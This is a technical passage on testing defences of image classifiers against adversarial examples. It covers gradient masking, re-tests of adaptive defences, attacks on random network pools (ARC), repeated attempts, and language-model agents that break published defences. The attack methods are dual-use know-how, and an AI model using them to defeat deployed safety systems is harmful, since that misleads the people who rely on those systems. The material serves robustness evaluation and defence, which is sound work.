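The average of the networks' probabilities is a natural substitute for a vote count. The attacker can replace a switching threshold with a steep curve or attack each route separately.

The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that using it in the forward pass as well made some attacks much weaker and others useless, since the attack then targets a classifier that the device doesn't run.

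One defence in that study, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to have 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.031. BPDA lowered that to 30%, while adversarial training alone gave about 50%. The encoding therefore made the network about 20 points less robust, although it had appeared to add 30 points in the original test.

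Purifiers combine random noise with a long clean-up calculation whose gradient may be hard to use. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives a gradient for attacking a defence that averages its outputs over several such runs. If $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_k$ are $k$ purified versions of the attacked image, the attacker uses

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{\hat x_i}\, L\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(\hat x_j),\; y\Big).$$

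### Signs of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that suggest an attack is failing for lack of a good gradient:

- **One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.** PGD can do everything FGSM can and more, so it should never do worse. LeapNet's much larger gain under PGD than under FGSM is a milder form of this sign.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** Examples transferred from another network left thermometer encoding with 67% accuracy, while the designers' direct attack left 80%.
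- **An unlimited budget does not give 100% success.** With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class.
- **Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example, a gradient attack should have found one too.
- **A larger budget does not help.** Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so success should rise with the budget.

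These checks take little compute, and a tester can run them on a few hundred images before starting the attacks that take much more. Passing all five does not prove that a defence is robust, because an attack can have good gradients and still optimise the wrong objective.

### Nine defences that adapt to each image

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that do extra calculations on each image as it arrives. Seven alter the image to remove any perturbation, while SODEF and closed-loop control change how the network processes it. RobustBench excludes randomised models and those that optimise during inference, so its standard test could not replace these evaluations.

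The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The fixed network is each defence's underlying network, tested without the defence. Running time is relative to that network.

| Defence | What it does at run time | Reported | Re-tested | Fixed network | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes inner values through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
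| Closed-loop control | Corrects the values after each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | Shifts the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Shifts the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Shifts the image until two altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Shifts the image one step towards what a second network rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
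| AID-purifier | Shifts the image in several steps towards what a second network rates as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Shifts the image until altered copies match each other but not other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model, ten times over | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The reported figure for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the original test. Its designers had claimed 50%.

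SODEF, HD, AID-purifier and contrastive purification each did worse than their own fixed network, but only AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is large. HD lost two points with one network but matched the fixed accuracy to within 0.2 points with two others, so it is safer to say that HD doesn't help than that it does harm. Croce and colleagues had to run contrastive purification on groups of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence.

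Anti-adversary scored the same as its fixed network, as its design would suggest. It makes the network more confident in its first answer, which almost never changes that answer, so it can only hinder attacks that rely on confidence. An attack that used only labels gave 66.6% with or without the defence.

The other four defences improved on their fixed networks, but those networks had little or no robustness. The best of the four, ADP, reached 33.7% robust accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training gives about 50% with a single run of the network. Similarly, on a dataset of house numbers, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or 25.0% under a longer attack, but Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training gives more than 40%. Improving on the fixed network may therefore be very weak evidence that a defence works well.

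Nearly all of these defences would also be too slow for a camera that produces a frame every 33 ms. If the fixed network takes 10 ms per image, only SODEF would finish in time, at 20 ms. ATLD+ would take 40 ms and SOAP more than five seconds.

### Why the original tests were wrong

Several teams had used AutoAttack to make adversarial examples on the fixed network, then tested the full defence on them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network, so with a robust fixed network most of the transferred images were unaltered. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on these images, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbation found for every image, whether or not it had fooled the fixed network.

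In SOAP's original tests, FGSM was a stronger attack than PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. SOAP purifies an image in several steps, and a simple BPDA attack uses only the gradient at the last step. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, which lowered SOAP's accuracy to 3.7%.

ADP's designers tested it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient. They didn't need an approximation, because the purifier consists of ordinary network operations whose exact gradient an attacker can calculate. Croce and colleagues used the exact gradient, with 200 draws at each of ten steps, and accuracy fell from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

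No single attack worked best against all nine defences, so the tester needs several attacks, including at least one that uses only the classifier's output labels and one transferred from the fixed network.

### Why average loss is the wrong target for a pool

When a defence selects a network at random from a pool, an attacker can average the loss over the whole pool exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that a test that uses this average to attack the defence can still miss adversarial examples.

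Suppose two classifiers each take a single number, $x$. One has the score $1 + x$ and the other $1 - x$, and a score below zero gives the wrong label. Both are correct at $x = 0$. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can fool the first by lowering $x$ to −1.5 or the second by raising it to 1.5, so a device that picks one at random should have 50% robust accuracy. But the two gradients at $x = 0$ are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so PGD stays at $x = 0$ and the measured robust accuracy is 100%.

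Starting PGD at a random point would solve this case, because the attack would then drift to one side. It does not help in the next one, where the input has two values and the scores are

$$s_1 = 1 + 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2, \qquad s_2 = 1 - 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 .$$

The input starts at zero, and the attacker can move it a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1. Moving it the full distance directly against the first classifier's weights lowers $s_1$ to −0.1 and fools that classifier. The same move with its $x_1$ part reversed fools the second. But PGD follows the average gradient, in which the $x_1$ parts cancel, so it lowers only $x_2$. Both scores fall to 0.34, and both labels are still correct.

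With the usual logistic loss, the attack finds the point with the highest average loss within the budget, but that point fools neither classifier. Its average loss is 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the move directly against one classifier. The attack's success depends on how many classifiers are wrong, not on their average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in real networks, where ten random restarts, which normally strengthen PGD, raised the measured accuracy of a ResNet-20 pool from 61.1% to 63.0%.

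### How ARC attacks a pool

ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers", deals with the networks one at a time:

1. Take the network that the device picks most often. Approximate it as linear around the current image, and find the nearest decision boundary and the direction to it.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to cross the boundary, if it is within reach, and scale the result to the step size.
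3. Check how many networks the new perturbation fools, weighted by how often the device picks them. Keep it unless the pool's expected accuracy has risen.
4. Do the same for each of the other networks, then repeat the whole cycle, keeping the total change within the budget.

In the example with two input values, ARC moves the input directly against one classifier and lowers accuracy to 50%. No perturbation within the budget fools both classifiers, so this is the best possible attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear two-class classifiers that all label an image correctly, ARC always finds an adversarial perturbation if one exists. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

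The ARC attack defeated Pinot and colleagues' pools on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for similar pools of two networks on three other datasets.

| Images and budget | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Pool, average-loss PGD | Pool, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| House numbers, 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

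On every dataset, the pool appeared to be at least 11 points better than the single network but turned out to be worse. Testing the single networks with PGD instead of ARC may exaggerate the final gap. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the selection probabilities under ARC, always using the first network gave the best result.

### Choosing the probabilities under attack

For the pools that random selection does help, later work by Dbouk and Shanbhag shows how to set the selection probabilities. The error under the worst attack is a convex function of the probabilities, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Their algorithm begins with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

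1. Attack the pool at its current probabilities.
2. Record the share of images, $g_n$, that each network $n$ gets wrong.
3. Subtract a small multiple of $g_n$ from each network's probability, then adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities and add up to 1.

The attack changes whenever the probabilities do, whereas EI-MTD's payoff table lists the attacks in advance. A weak attack in the first step would make the answer unreliable, so average-loss PGD would be a bad choice there.

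On one pool of five MobileNetV1 networks, the algorithm never selected the fifth, so the device doesn't have to store it. Robust accuracy was 48.9%, up from 48.1% with equal probabilities, and clean accuracy was 78.7%, up from 76.7%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also give a rule of thumb for adding a network to a pool. If the pool has $m$ networks and the last has robust error $\eta_m$, the next should have

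$$\eta_{m+1} \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{m}\Big)\,\eta_m .$$

For example, if the fifth network is wrong on 55% of attacked images, the sixth should be wrong on no more than 66%. The limit tightens as the pool grows.

A well-trained random pool can save a lot of computation. Four ResNet-18s trained with BARRE had 52.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for one adversarially trained network. A fixed ensemble that ran four networks on every image and combined their outputs reached 52.2%, but used four times as much computation as the pool. Its clean accuracy was 85.1%, 1.5 points higher than the pool's. The random pool would therefore suit a device that has enough memory for four networks but little time to run them.

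### Repeated attempts

If a random defence labels attacked image $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, it survives $N$ independent attempts with probability $p_i^N$. Over $n$ test images, robust accuracy after $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,N}.$$

The tester has to estimate $p_i$ separately for each image, because the average for one attempt is not enough to calculate robust accuracy over repeated attempts. Suppose a defence has 80% robust accuracy on one attempt. If it always labels the same 80% of images correctly and always fails on the rest, its robust accuracy is still 80% after ten attempts. If it instead has an independent 80% chance of labelling each image correctly on each attempt, its robust accuracy falls to about 11%.

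In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, robust accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose. The attacker only had to resend the same image and needed no knowledge of the network. A version that reused the same noise for every image kept the same accuracy however many attempts the attacker made.

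They also used PGD to check whether fixing the noise made defences easier to attack. Randomised smoothing was equally robust with fixed or random noise once it used about five noisy copies of each input. An energy-based purifier also gave nearly identical results with both. DiffPure, a purifier based on an image-generating model, had 88% robust accuracy with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched the random version.

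Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the purification rather than the randomness, but the 16-point jump from adding a second noise pattern needs more explanation. If the attack did not average over the two patterns, its steps may have worked against each other, which would be gradient masking. An attack that averages over both would show whether this happened.

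Keeping the same random draw permanently would turn the device into a fixed model. A reasonable compromise is to keep one draw while an object stays in view and make a new one for the next object. An attacker with a printed sign then gets one attempt per passing car instead of 30 per second, though a successful attack lasts for the car's whole approach.

### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents can now do some of the work of attacking an unusual defence, which used to take experts days or weeks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could break published defences for image classifiers. An attack counted as a break if it cut accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images. By mid-2025, the agents together could break 37% of the defences in real research code and 87% of a set that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises.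 Claude Opus 4 by itself broke 30% of the real ones.

In the preprint of the same work, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain where the agents got stuck. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 exercises, and each agent had to complete four steps per defence. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and extended the attack to PGD for 11. Many failures were unrelated to robustness. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

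The cost was between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Models have improved much since mid-2025, so current agents can probably break many more defences. Agents have also begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

Cheap attacks weaken any defence that mainly makes the attacker's work tedious. *Obfuscated Gradients* argued that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The same applies to defences whose only strength is an obscure file format, an awkward gradient or a complicated sequence of steps, because an agent can work through these for a few dollars.

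Defences that replace their models on a schedule are also at risk. Even if old adversarial examples don't transfer to the new models, weekly replacement fails once an agent can develop an attack in a day, because the attack then works for the remaining six days. A manufacturer would have to replace the models daily, or use models whose robustness doesn't depend on the attacker running out of time. Secretly drawing a model at random from a pool is more resistant, because extra effort doesn't help the attacker guess the draw, but it doesn't protect against a perturbation that fools every model in the pool.

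Manufacturers can use the same agents to test a defence before release. If an agent breaks the defence, the manufacturer has a working attack to defend against. If the agent fails, the manufacturer should find out at which step, since an agent that couldn't run the code has not tested the defence.

### A reporting checklist

For a random defence, the main robustness figure should combine the worst attack on each image with the average over draws:

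$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\; p_i(a),$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability of a correct label for image $i$ under attack $a$. If the tester estimates these probabilities by sampling, one set of draws should identify the worst attack and a new set should measure it. Otherwise, the minimum will tend to pick out unlucky draws and make the defence look weaker than it is.

The last column below shows a complete report for an invented camera that picks one of five networks for each image.

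| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker level | What the attacker has, what stays secret, the goal and the budget | All five networks and the selection rule, but not the draw; any wrong label; 8/255 |
| Static baseline | The best fixed model with the same memory and deadline, under equally strong attacks | One larger network: 84% clean, 49% robust |
| Clean accuracy | Final labels from the whole system, with no operator | 82% |
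| Worst case over attacks | The formula above, with a list of the attacks | 51% under average-loss PGD, ARC, Square and transfer attacks; 46% if the draw leaks |
| Random draws | The number per attack step and for the final score, with evidence that more make no difference | All five networks at every step, so no sampling |
| Repeated attempts | Robust accuracy after a realistic number of attempts | 38% after ten |
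| Worst-case latency | The slowest image under attack, in the lowest power mode the device uses | 29 ms, for a 33 ms frame |
| Energy | Joules per image, on ordinary inputs and under a slowdown attack | 0.2 J in both cases |
| Memory | Storage for every configuration, and peak working memory | 55 MB stored, 80 MB at peak |

The 51% robust accuracy of this camera's pool has to be judged against a static baseline. The fixed network reaches 49% but is two points more accurate on clean images, so the pool is better overall only if more than half of all inputs are attacks. When an attacker sends the same image ten times, the pool falls to 38%, while the fixed network stays at 49%.
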